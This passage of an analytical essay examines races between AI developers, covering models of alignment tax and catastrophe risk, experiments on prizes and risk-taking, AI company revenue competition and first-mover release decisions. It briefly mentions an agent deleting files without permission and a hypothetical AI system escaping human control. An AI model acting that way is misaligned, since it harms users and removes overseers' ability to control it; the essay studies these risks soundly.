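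| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

It takes both the contest and the uncounted hazard to produce such a fast race. If arriving first brought no reward, the risk would be 12 percent. If each laboratory counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 percent. With both, the risk is 75 percent, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much benefit from a delay to offset the same loss in the contest.

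Gan assumed the figures in the first row and fitted the contest's decisiveness, k, to them. The fit determines only the product of k and the stakes' share of total value, so doubling k and halving that share would produce the same race. The model can't be used to tell whether real laboratories hurry because a month matters a great deal to who wins or because second place is worth so little.

The effect is much smaller in a less alarming scenario, where racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk. A laboratory will then accept a month of delay if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the main scenario. A common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 4 percent. Gan's conclusion that the contest is the main cause is also weaker here, because removing the reward for arriving first closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91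 percent in the main scenario.

Both scenarios assume that safety research makes progress during the extra time. If it produced nothing useful, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anybody down. If it were 25 percent more productive than in the main scenario, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories would respond by raising the share of computing power used for their research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

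When safety research becomes more productive in Gan's model, laboratories use part of the improvement to move faster. The improvement therefore helps less than a lower alignment tax does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where halving the tax could eliminate the risk.

In Gan's model, the number of laboratories matters partly because each new entrant brings its own computing power while the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays the same. Each laboratory then takes a smaller share of the danger into account as others enter. If each entrant instead adds its own hazard, individual laboratories need not race harder, and once there are more than three, they can slow down. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

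### When one laboratory slows down alone

A laboratory might try to escape this cycle by committing to a slower pace. Gan calculates how two rivals would respond. The chances of winning below follow from Gan's formulas.

| Careful laboratory's research share | Its chance of winning | Each rival's research share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if a rule held all three to the careful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
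| 50% (no restraint) | 33% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 19% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 14% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 1% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a laboratory that almost stops its research achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule setting the same pace would bring. Its rivals still produce most of the danger, and they slow down only partly.

Moderate restraint, however, at a 5 percent research share, lowers the careful laboratory's expected value by only about 3 percent under Gan's payoff formula. Its chance of winning falls by more than half, but the industry's chance of survival rises from 25 to 35 percent. Each rival's expected value rises by roughly 60 percent, since the rivals gain both the extra safety and the careful laboratory's lost chances. A board might find that hard to accept even if its own company loses little. Slowing to 0.06 percent would reduce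 the careful laboratory's expected value by about a fifth.

These losses are small because the starting risk is so high. A laboratory that believed the risk from racing was 10 percent would gain much less from making the industry safer but would have just as much reason to fear falling behind.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every participant better off. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can make rivals either slow down or speed up. When the careful laboratory slows, its rivals become more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. But when several laboratories are level, each month of speed also changes a rival's chance of winning more than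 it did before, which encourages haste.

When one laboratory shows restraint, its rivals slow down too if the stakes, V − L, are more than N(N − 2) times the loser's payoff, where N is the number of laboratories. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down. The stakes must be more than three times the loser's payoff with three laboratories, eight times with four, and fifteen times with five. Gan's main scenario has three laboratories and stakes exactly three times the loser's payoff, so a very small act of restraint has no effect on the rivals' speed. With four laboratories and the same payoffs, the rivals would speed up.

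Larger stakes make each laboratory race harder to begin with, but they also make its rivals more likely to slow down in response to a small act of restraint. The careful laboratory still has to make a commitment it can't quietly abandon. If it has promised to use 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, it would gain by returning to a faster pace once its rivals had slowed.

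## Experiments and field evidence on stakes and risk-taking

The laboratories and states in these models make the best choice available to them, but real people may not. If the argument about rising stakes also applies to real people, they should take more risks as the gap between winning and losing widens. Researchers can test this by changing only the prizes in a contest, but the experiment most like an AI race did not do this.

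### An AI race with a constant prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned a little each round, more for unsafe choices than for safe ones.

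A winner who had made unsafe choices risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who chose unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. If players tied, each faced a risk calculated the same way from their own choices, but an outright loser faced none.

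In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two participants who always choose safe get 59 units each. The table shows each participant's expected payoff if both always choose unsafe, and how often participants actually chose unsafe after the first round. The predictions come from a model that Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In this model, better-paid strategies become more common.

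| Maximum risk | Expected payoff if both always choose unsafe | Predicted unsafe choices | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 units | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 units | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 units | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would choose safe more often at 90 percent than at 60. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent cut the payoff from mutual recklessness by three quarters, yet participants were just as reckless. They were somewhat more reckless at 10 percent, a condition the researchers added after seeing the first results. The model comes close to these figures only when payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread.

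Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest other pattern the researchers found was imitation. If a participant had just played safe and was about level with the opponent, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the participant's odds of an unsafe choice by about 80 percent, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 65 percent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both participants had played safe, being one step further behind was associated with an increase in the chance of an unsafe choice from, for example, 50 percent to 57 percent. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and is not significant when the analysis leaves out each participant's first move. Among participants who had just played unsafe, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to do it again. These results are also correlations that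 the researchers looked for after their main hypotheses had failed.

The prize was 100 units in every condition, and an outright loser never got any of it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of competitive position, not of stakes. It offers some support for the idea that one developer's safety cuts lead another to make cuts too, but it can't show whether a £20 prize would have produced more unsafe choices than a £2 one.

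Pham and colleagues ran the same race with seven language models as players, again with a constant prize. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, but its choices followed no clear rule, whereas people mostly responded to their opponent's last move. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, almost always choosing unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

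Individual models also varied much less than people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while the two Claude models' games fell almost entirely into two. The models were also very sensitive to instructions. In the models given this test, changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured appetite for risk predicted almost nothing about how they played.

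Such players may not understand the race well. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the players' positions correctly only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but simulated races are still a poor guide to what human executives would do.

### Widening the gap between winner and loser

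Reviewing earlier laboratory tournaments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all or when they have little chance of winning. One experiment on sabotage is especially useful because it varied the gap between the prizes separately from their total.

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) put 336 students into groups of one employer and three workers. Workers chose how much effort to make and, in most versions, how much to sabotage the other two, on a scale from 0 to 50. Effort and sabotage both cost them money. The worker with the highest output, which depended partly on luck, won the larger prize. Unlike cutting one's own safety, sabotage hurts a rival directly, but both improve one's own chances at the expense of what the group produces.

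The employer could divide a total of 300 units in five ways. Moving down the table, the prize grows and the loser's payoff shrinks.

| Winner gets | Each loser gets | Difference | Predicted rise in sabotage over equal pay | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 84 | 48 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 164 | 68 | 96 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 196 | 52 | 144 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 228 | 36 | 192 | 16 | 8.2 |

Sabotage rose with the stakes, as the theory predicts, but only about half as steeply overall. Moving from equal pay to a small pay difference had roughly the predicted effect, but quadrupling the difference from 48 to 192 less than doubled the rise in sabotage above its equal-pay level. The existence of a pay difference seems to have mattered more than its size.

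Employers could also choose a total of 600 units, which gave everyone 100 more but left the difference between the prizes unchanged, so the smallest contest paid 232 and 184 instead of 132 and 84. Workers made more effort, apparently in return for the employer's generosity, but sabotage changed by only about half a unit, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that destructive behaviour responds to the stakes, V − L, rather than to the size of the prize alone.

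One weakness is that the employers chose the prizes. Because each group played together for 30 rounds, employers who chose a wide gap between them may have led groups that were already behaving differently. The statistical analysis reduces this problem, but only random assignment would have removed it.

### Cheating for larger sums

Experiments on lying give similar results when people compete. Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2014), in *Honesty in tournaments*, had pairs of people compete by reporting private die rolls, and found that people were more honest when the difference between the prizes was small. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, paid people for self-reported performance, and found that they lied more in a winner-take-all tournament than when they were paid a fixed rate for each unit of work.

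Without a rival, larger sums can make people lie less. Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, showed 560 participants a number from one to six and paid them according to the number they reported. Reporting a six paid 60 cents, €6 or €24, depending on the group. Lying carried no penalty, but people lied much less in the €24 group than in the other two.

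Le Maux and colleagues explain this by supposing that people worry more about their reputation when they stand to gain more from a lie. In that case the reason to be honest grows with the reward, whereas a fine with a legal maximum can't keep growing. If executives feel the same way about cutting safety, a larger prize would not necessarily make them more likely to do it.

Their review of earlier work suggests that higher rewards generally produce more lying in games where one person deceives another, but mostly have no effect in games without an opponent. But they warn that lying to another player also changes how much a person earns compared with that player, so the results reflect attitudes to inequality as well as to honesty.

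### Crashes in motor racing

Motor racing offers larger prizes and physical danger. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, examined 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock car series. They measured how much more the top 20 finishers earned on average than the rest, a difference that ranged from about $8,000 to $22,000. They measured danger by the number of caution laps, which averaged 38 per race and which drivers complete at reduced speed while crews clear the track.

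Across all 28 races, the prize gap had almost no relation to the number of caution laps. But the estimate is imprecise and is compatible with an extra $1,000 adding or removing about three laps.

Becker and Huselid found a different pattern when they separated the races with very large prize gaps, above roughly $14,000. In that range, each extra $1,000 went with about 4.5 more caution laps, or 12 percent of the average. Below it, where most races fell, each extra $1,000 went with about 5.5 fewer caution laps, so higher stakes accompanied safer driving.

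The result for very large gaps is fragile because it rests on only three races. It falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and it weakens considerably when the analysis includes the Daytona race, which had by far the season's largest purse. Becker and Huselid excluded Daytona because they feared its money and prestige would distort the results. They ask readers to treat the safety findings very cautiously.

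Their evidence on performance is stronger. Drivers did better as the prize gap widened, but the improvement almost stopped once the gap exceeded the average. *Prize Structure and Performance*, which covers 1,114 NASCAR races from 1975 to 2009, also supports this link, but it doesn't settle the question about safety.

Football provides a better comparison, though a less direct measure of danger. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a study by Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta of a rule change that increased the rewards for winning. The same teams also played in a competition whose rewards did not change, which helps rule out other causes. After the change, teams tended to use more forwards and take more shots on goal, but they also used more defenders and received more yellow cards. Yellow cards are only a rough measure of sabotage, and the study doesn't involve a disaster that could hurt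 both teams.

### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists competing to be the first to publish a discovery are more like AI developers than racing drivers are. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. An international database provides objective quality scores for each structure, and Hill and Stein could estimate how important a structure would be before anyone had completed it.

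Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with structures at the 10th. Jotwell, an online journal of reviews, reports that the more important ones attracted 30 percent more entries to the database, and that teams finished them two months sooner. Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an average structure into the bottom quarter. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the low-quality structures since 1971 up to standard would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

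Important structures took less time to work out, which counts against the explanation that their quality was lower because they were harder. The effect was also weaker among scientists in government-funded groups whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Both facts support the view that the race to publish caused the loss of quality.

Teams rushed even though losing did not hurt them much. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work, though the winners received more attention. So people can cut corners even when a contest is not winner-take-all.

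But not all of this should be attributed to stakes. Hill and Stein argue that a more important discovery attracts more rivals, which increases the risk of being beaten. The earlier calculations suggest that if importance multiplied the winner's and loser's rewards by the same factor, the larger rewards alone need not change anyone's choice, while additional rivals still could. The study can't fully separate the effect of larger rewards from the effect of more rivals, and in AI a larger prize would probably also attract more competitors.

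### Microseconds and £2 prizes

High-frequency trading comes close to the case where any lead wins, but each prize is tiny. When a share price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may briefly remain open on other exchanges. Trading firms race to accept these offers before their owners cancel them.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races at the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market records leave out failed attempts, so they show only the winner. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the researchers obtained the full record of 2.2 billion messages for 43 trading days in 2015.

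The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Small random delays in the exchange's computers let the slightly later message win in only about 4 percent of races. A firm that added a 20-microsecond safety check would therefore lose many of these races, even though no customer could notice the delay.

The average race to trade was worth about £2, and the 90th percentile was only about £7. But there were an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, so the races were worth more than £100,000 a day across all 100. A firm that was always slightly late would miss most of that. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges to win these races.

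A developer's losses from an alignment tax can build up in the same way if the same small handicap decides nearly every contest.

A lead of a few microseconds is so decisive because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. It would matter much less if an exchange collected orders for a short interval and processed them together. The study doesn't show that trading firms abandoned any safety checks to gain speed, only that they would have had a reason to.

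### From individuals to organisations

The participants in these experiments were mostly anonymous individuals playing for small sums. An AI company has a board, lawyers and a reputation, and it takes months to make decisions, while students in the experiments took seconds. Becker and Huselid raise a similar concern about evidence from sport, because short bursts of effort differ from the choices employees make over many years. They add that a racing driver works with a team of about 30, and that race officials can penalize aggressive driving or remove a driver from the race.

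Some restraints that organisations use also work in the laboratory. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 when Harbring and Irlenbusch's instructions called it sabotage instead of using neutral language. It fell to 4.4 when group members could exchange messages, partly because they agreed on equal pay. The benefit of talking disappeared in the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to protect. This is worrying for a race in which a company might believe the next system will be the last one that matters. Safety cuts in a real company may also be hard to recognize, since a shorter testing period can look like an ordinary scheduling decision.

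Employers in the same experiment chose the prizes, so they could reduce the stakes. They chose unequal prizes about 85 percent of the time when sabotage was impossible, but only 59 percent when workers could sabotage one another. A company can likewise reduce the stakes of its bonuses and promotions, but it can't set how much it would gain by beating its rivals.

Organisations may also select for people who are more willing to cut corners. Faravelli and colleagues let participants choose between being paid at a fixed rate and competing in a tournament, and the more dishonest participants chose the tournament more often. If highly competitive companies attract similar people, experiments that assign participants at random could underestimate how much corner-cutting happens in those companies. But cautious people may also join an AI company to make it safer, so selection could either increase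 or reduce corner-cutting.

Concern for reputation can encourage haste as well as caution. The scientists in Hill and Stein's study had careers and professional standing to protect, but they still rushed because they earned that standing by being first. An AI company might face both pressures, since customers could punish it for an accident but also admire it for having the best model.

Studies in several different settings have found that people behave worse when winning is worth more relative to losing. This probably holds for organisations too, but the size of the effect does not carry over. Nobody has tested how a board responds when a prize grows from $10 billion to $1 trillion and an accident could destroy the company. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, sabotage rose more slowly as the stakes grew, so extrapolating linearly from a few pounds to billions would be a mistake.

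## Commercial AI: how much a small lead is worth

In 2026 OpenAI lost first place in revenue to Anthropic, so there is now some direct evidence of what second place is worth to an AI company. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's. By April 2026, Anthropic was ahead.

| Revenue at an annual rate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Second place as a share of first |
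|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion | 43% |
| Early April 2026 | over $30 billion | about $24 billion | about 80% |
| July and August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion | about 62% |

The April figures come from Mediafax's *Anthropic raportează pentru prima dată venituri mai mari decât rivalul său OpenAI*. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the others, except OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025, which is the two companies' combined $30 billion minus Anthropic's $9 billion. All the figures are unaudited extrapolations from recent revenue to a full year. The two companies also share revenue with their cloud partners on different terms, so the comparison is rough.

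OpenAI lost the lead and still roughly doubled its revenue in eight months. By October, PYMNTS put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $50 billion, about three quarters of Anthropic's, which was $67 billion based on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

The revenue gap between first and second place grew from about $12 billion at the end of 2025 to $17 billion in the autumn, but it fell from 57 to 26 percent of the leader's revenue. If revenue is a fair stand-in for the payoffs, then over those months a fixed fine became a weaker reason to accept an alignment tax, while the risk of a shared disaster became a stronger one. But one year's revenue may be a poor guide to the value of leading a mature market.

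### What could keep a leader in front

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways an early lead could grow. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A laboratory whose programmers have the best model builds the next one faster. Customers whose AI agents have learned their habits lose that personalization if they change supplier. Leading models cost more with each generation, so a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Revenue also buys computing power, which produces better models and more revenue (You and Bye). Anthropic spent an estimated $10 billion on computing in the third quarter and earned $1.70 for every dollar spent.

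OpenAI lost its lead despite these advantages. With 900 million weekly users and almost three times its rival's revenue, it should have benefited most from user data and the money to buy chips. Perhaps everyday conversations don't teach a model much about the programming work that drove Anthropic's growth. Choi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that data helps a leader less when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops improving the model.

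The market is concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI take 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. The two have switched first and second place, but the other 32 startups share only 11 percent of the revenue.

Programming looks closer to winner-take-all. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies receive 70 percent of business spending on AI coding tools, and that one of them has most of the market and is pulling away. So the leader must earn more than $17 billion and the runner-up less than $7 billion. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, estimates that leads on test scores lose half their value in six to 12 months, but that switching costs don't fade in the same way. Customers have built Anthropic's Claude Code into the systems they use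 to test and release software, so replacing it involves much more than choosing another model.

### How easily customers move

In April 2026, 34.4 percent of the businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. By September the shares were 43.8 and 40.6 percent, the technology publication Big Technology reports. Only 55.9 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.5 percent, over half of the AI buyers, must have paid both companies. These businesses can move work between their two suppliers fairly easily. Ramp's customers are mostly American, so this may not hold elsewhere.

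Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied which models customers used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025, and the leading model usually led for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December had about 30 percent of usage in September and none in February, before any of them had been released. An earlier analysis of the same marketplace, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that usage of an improved model levels off within a few weeks of its release.

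OpenRouter's customers are unusually young companies, and the site is designed to make switching easy, so other businesses probably switch models more slowly. Demirer and colleagues also found that about half of firms used several models by mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90 percent of their usage to one.

A new model doesn't always take customers from a rival. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older versions of Sonnet, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 grew without an immediate loss to anyone else. A developer can also find buyers for a model well short of the frontier, because different uses need different levels of ability. On an index that combines eight tests, the models people used for programming in late 2025 averaged 51 out of 100, and those they used for translation averaged 32. The best available model scored over 70, but about 90 percent of usage went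 to models scoring 60 or less.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores. Yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025, so customers evidently pay for something the scores don't measure. That may be changing. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

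In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. If customers see two models as identical, either company can win them all by charging slightly less, so prices fall until neither makes a profit. If one model is slightly better, it might take nearly all the sales, but its owner could charge only a little above cost before customers switched to its rival. Such a contest would be highly decisive, but the prize would be small. A fixed fine would deter corner-cutting well, but the loser would make almost no profit, so the risk of a disaster would have to be high to justify paying the alignment tax.

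Narayanan and Kapur think the laboratories will escape this trap by selling complete business systems that are hard to replace. If they succeed, having the lead when customers choose a supplier will be worth more than it is now.

### What 5 percent, or a month, is worth

Prices give a rough estimate of what a small lead is worth. In Demirer and colleagues' data, each extra point on the index goes with a price about 3.9 percent higher. A 5 percent alignment tax would lower a 70-point model's score by 3.5 points. To sell as much as a rival without the tax, its developer would have to charge about 13 percent less. The discount ranges from 10 to 17 percent, depending on which other model features the analysis controls for.

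If both developers sold the same amount at those prices, the careful one would get 47 percent of their combined revenue. That share corresponds to a decisiveness, m, of about 2.7 in the ratio formula for contests, or between 2 and 3.5 across the range of discounts. This is much closer to a market that customers divide in proportion to quality (m = 1) than to one in which a 5 percent difference settles the result (m = 50).

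The best score rose from about 8 in late 2022 to over 70 in December 2025, or roughly 1.7 points a month. At that rate, a developer one month behind would have to charge about 6 percent less, and a 5 percent tax would put a developer about two months behind. In the head-start formula, this gives a k of about 0.07 per month, close to Gan's value of 0.075, which was chosen to fit a scenario. The agreement is partly luck, since the estimate from prices describes how two companies divide current revenue, while Gan's describes who wins a lasting prize.

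The estimate has other weaknesses. Better models may cost more to run, which would raise their prices without making a lead more valuable. Demirer and colleagues warn that a point near the top of the index may not mean the same improvement as a point near the bottom. And if models now improve faster than they did between 2022 and 2025, being a month behind costs more.

Customers' responses to prices also suggest that a small advantage doesn't win the whole market. Among companies offering the same model, a 10 percent lower price was associated with usage that was only slightly more than 10 percent higher. If small advantages were decisive, nearly everyone would have bought from the cheapest seller. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also finds that overall demand responds weakly to price, though hobbyists are much more sensitive to it than businesses with critical work.

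A modest loss of revenue can remove all of a company's profit. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the third quarter, which means $89 of costs for every $100 of revenue. If it had to cut prices by 13 percent and sold the same amount, that $100 would fall to $87 and it would lose $2. A 10 percent cut would leave a profit of about $1.

A month's delay can also cost far more than 6 percent if the model is the first to do something customers badly want. You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed such a threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, or almost 50 percent a month. If the same growth had started a month later, revenue throughout that period would have been about a third lower. Because OpenAI's revenue was growing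 too, much of the shortfall would have been income that was delayed rather than lost to a rival.

### When being first leads to early release

Choi and colleagues model two companies that can release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. The first company to release keeps more than half the market if the other follows. It learns from the release whether its product is safe, and withdraws it if it isn't.

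Suppose two companies have products so similar that either both are safe or neither is. There is a 55 percent chance that they are unsafe, and a period of testing would show whether they are. A safe product earns $10 billion in each of two periods, while an unsafe one causes a disaster that costs its seller $10 billion in liability. If both companies sell at once, they split the profits or the liability.

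An immediate release has a 45 percent chance of earning $10 billion and a 55 percent chance of costing $10 billion, so it loses $1 billion on average. If both companies wait, they avoid this loss and still divide the later market equally. But if only one waits, the other gains market share, and each extra 10 percentage points is worth $450 million on average.

| Share the first company keeps | What the companies do |
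|---|---|
| Under 61% | Both wait |
| 61% to 72% | Both wait or both release, depending on what each expects |
| Over 72% | Both release immediately |

If the first company keeps 80 percent, the extra 30 points are worth $1.35 billion, which more than covers the loss from releasing early. Both companies therefore release, neither gains any share, and each is $500 million worse off than if both had waited. In the middle range, a company would wait if it expected its rival to wait. If it expected the rival to release, it would release too, because it would bear only half of the $1 billion loss and would avoid falling behind. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by the fear of missing out.

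Similar technology makes such a race more likely. If the companies' risks were unrelated, both products would be safe only 20 percent of the time, so releasing first would rarely take customers from a rival with a working product. Immediate release would be the better choice regardless of what the rival did only if the first company kept over 99 percent of the market.

As in the earlier models, scaling up the profits and the liability together changes nothing. But if only the profits double, an immediate release earns $3.5 billion on average, and a company would release at once even without a rival. Reducing competition therefore wouldn't help.

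OpenAI's early lead did not last. Its share of the two leading companies' combined revenue fell from about three quarters in 2025 to about 43 percent by the autumn of 2026. In coding tools, the leader earns over 71 percent of the top two companies' combined revenue. We can't tell from these shares whether either market is in a race, because the example's risk and liability are invented, but they suggest that the pressure to release early is stronger for coding tools than for AI in general.

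### When companies wait for each other

A rival's release can also be useful because it shows whether a similar product is safe. Suppose the risk is 60 percent, testing catches only three quarters of unsafe products, and the first company keeps just 55 percent of the market. The other figures are as before.

| Choice | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Both release immediately | $1 billion each |
| One releases and the other waits | $0.2 billion for the first, $1.8 billion for the other |
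| Both test and wait | $0.69 billion each |

Each company does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither releases, even though both would earn more by releasing together. If the first company kept 80 percent of the market instead, both would release. A first-mover advantage can therefore prevent this kind of delay, as well as cause companies to rush.

Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, companies tend to shift from racing to waiting for each other as risk rises. At even higher risk, no company releases early, even if they cooperate.

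Choi and colleagues call the waiting "insufficient entry" because it reduces the companies' combined profits, but it may be better for everyone else. A company pays only part of the damage from a disaster, and when the total harm is large enough, society usually does best if both companies wait. A company also receives only part of the benefits of a safe product, so for a company without rivals, they set the ideal liability below the total damage. If a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and customers gain $3 for every dollar of the company's profit, the ideal liability is $25 billion. With two companies, a first-mover advantage can still cause a race even if liability is set this way.

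All of this assumes that a company can stop the harm by withdrawing a dangerous product, and that the disaster doesn't hurt a rival that waited. Those assumptions are reasonable for a customer service agent that gives bad advice. But nobody could count on learning from a rival's mistake if the mistake were an AI system that escaped human control.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Businesses do pay for reliability. *State of AI* reports that many OpenRouter customers accept higher prices for quality, stability or a supplier they trust. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, listed outages and complaints about declining quality among the threats to Anthropic's lead. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes names maintaining trust and accuracy as one of the company's main challenges. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues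 that concern about safety slows adoption in uses where mistakes have serious consequences, such as detecting sepsis in hospital patients.

So some safety work should win customers. An agent that deletes files without permission is both misaligned and a bad product, and its users will soon notice. A developer that fixes the problem could recover the 13 percent discount estimated earlier, or more.

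Protection against a rare catastrophe is much harder to sell. A customer can see how often a model fails at its daily work, but not whether the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Even a customer who knew the chance would have little reason to pay for protection, because almost all the damage would fall on others. Suppose a safety method reduces the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The method is worth $500 million a year to the public, but a business that would suffer a hundred-thousandth of the damage gains only $5,000. If the method also makes its $1 million AI service 5 percent less useful, the business loses about $50,000, so it will prefer a supplier that doesn't use the method.

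Demand for reliability therefore reduces the alignment tax most for failures that are frequent and harm the buyer. It could also draw effort away from rarer dangers, since a developer with a limited safety budget has a commercial reason to spend it on failures customers can see.

### Slow customers and fast laboratories

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They see such obstacles as something to reform, not as a reason to expect little from AI.

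If they are right, a small lead should usually be less decisive. A hospital that needs two years to reorganise its work around AI gains little from a model that arrives a month earlier, and rivals can catch up before the leader makes much use of its advantage. Big Technology cites surveys by the research firm Gartner that are consistent with this. Only 13 percent of chief information officers think their organisations have gained significant or transformational value from AI, and only a quarter of procurement leaders have redesigned jobs because of it. But organisations buy AI much faster than they reorganise around it. The number of customers paying Anthropic over $100,000 a year rose from 1,500 to 11,900 in the first half of 2026.

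Slow adoption could also protect a leader. An organisation that has spent two years building its work around one supplier won't want to start again for a model that is 5 percent better. A short lead would then matter a lot in the months when many large customers were choosing, and very little afterwards. Slow adoption also doesn't help a late developer when the law rewards whoever arrives first, as with patents.

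A laboratory can use a model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators, and a lead could grow fastest there. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If agents start to pass, a month's lead could become much more valuable inside a laboratory while its customers are still reorganising around an earlier model.

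## Military competition: when a small lead could be decisive

OpenAI kept growing after it lost first place in revenue in 2026, but a state that loses a war may permanently lose its territory or independence, and no court will make the victor return them. The loser's payoff can therefore fall close to zero. In a contest with a decisiveness, m, of 10, a government in that position would accept a 5 percent alignment tax only if skipping it carried at least a 25.1 percent risk of disaster.

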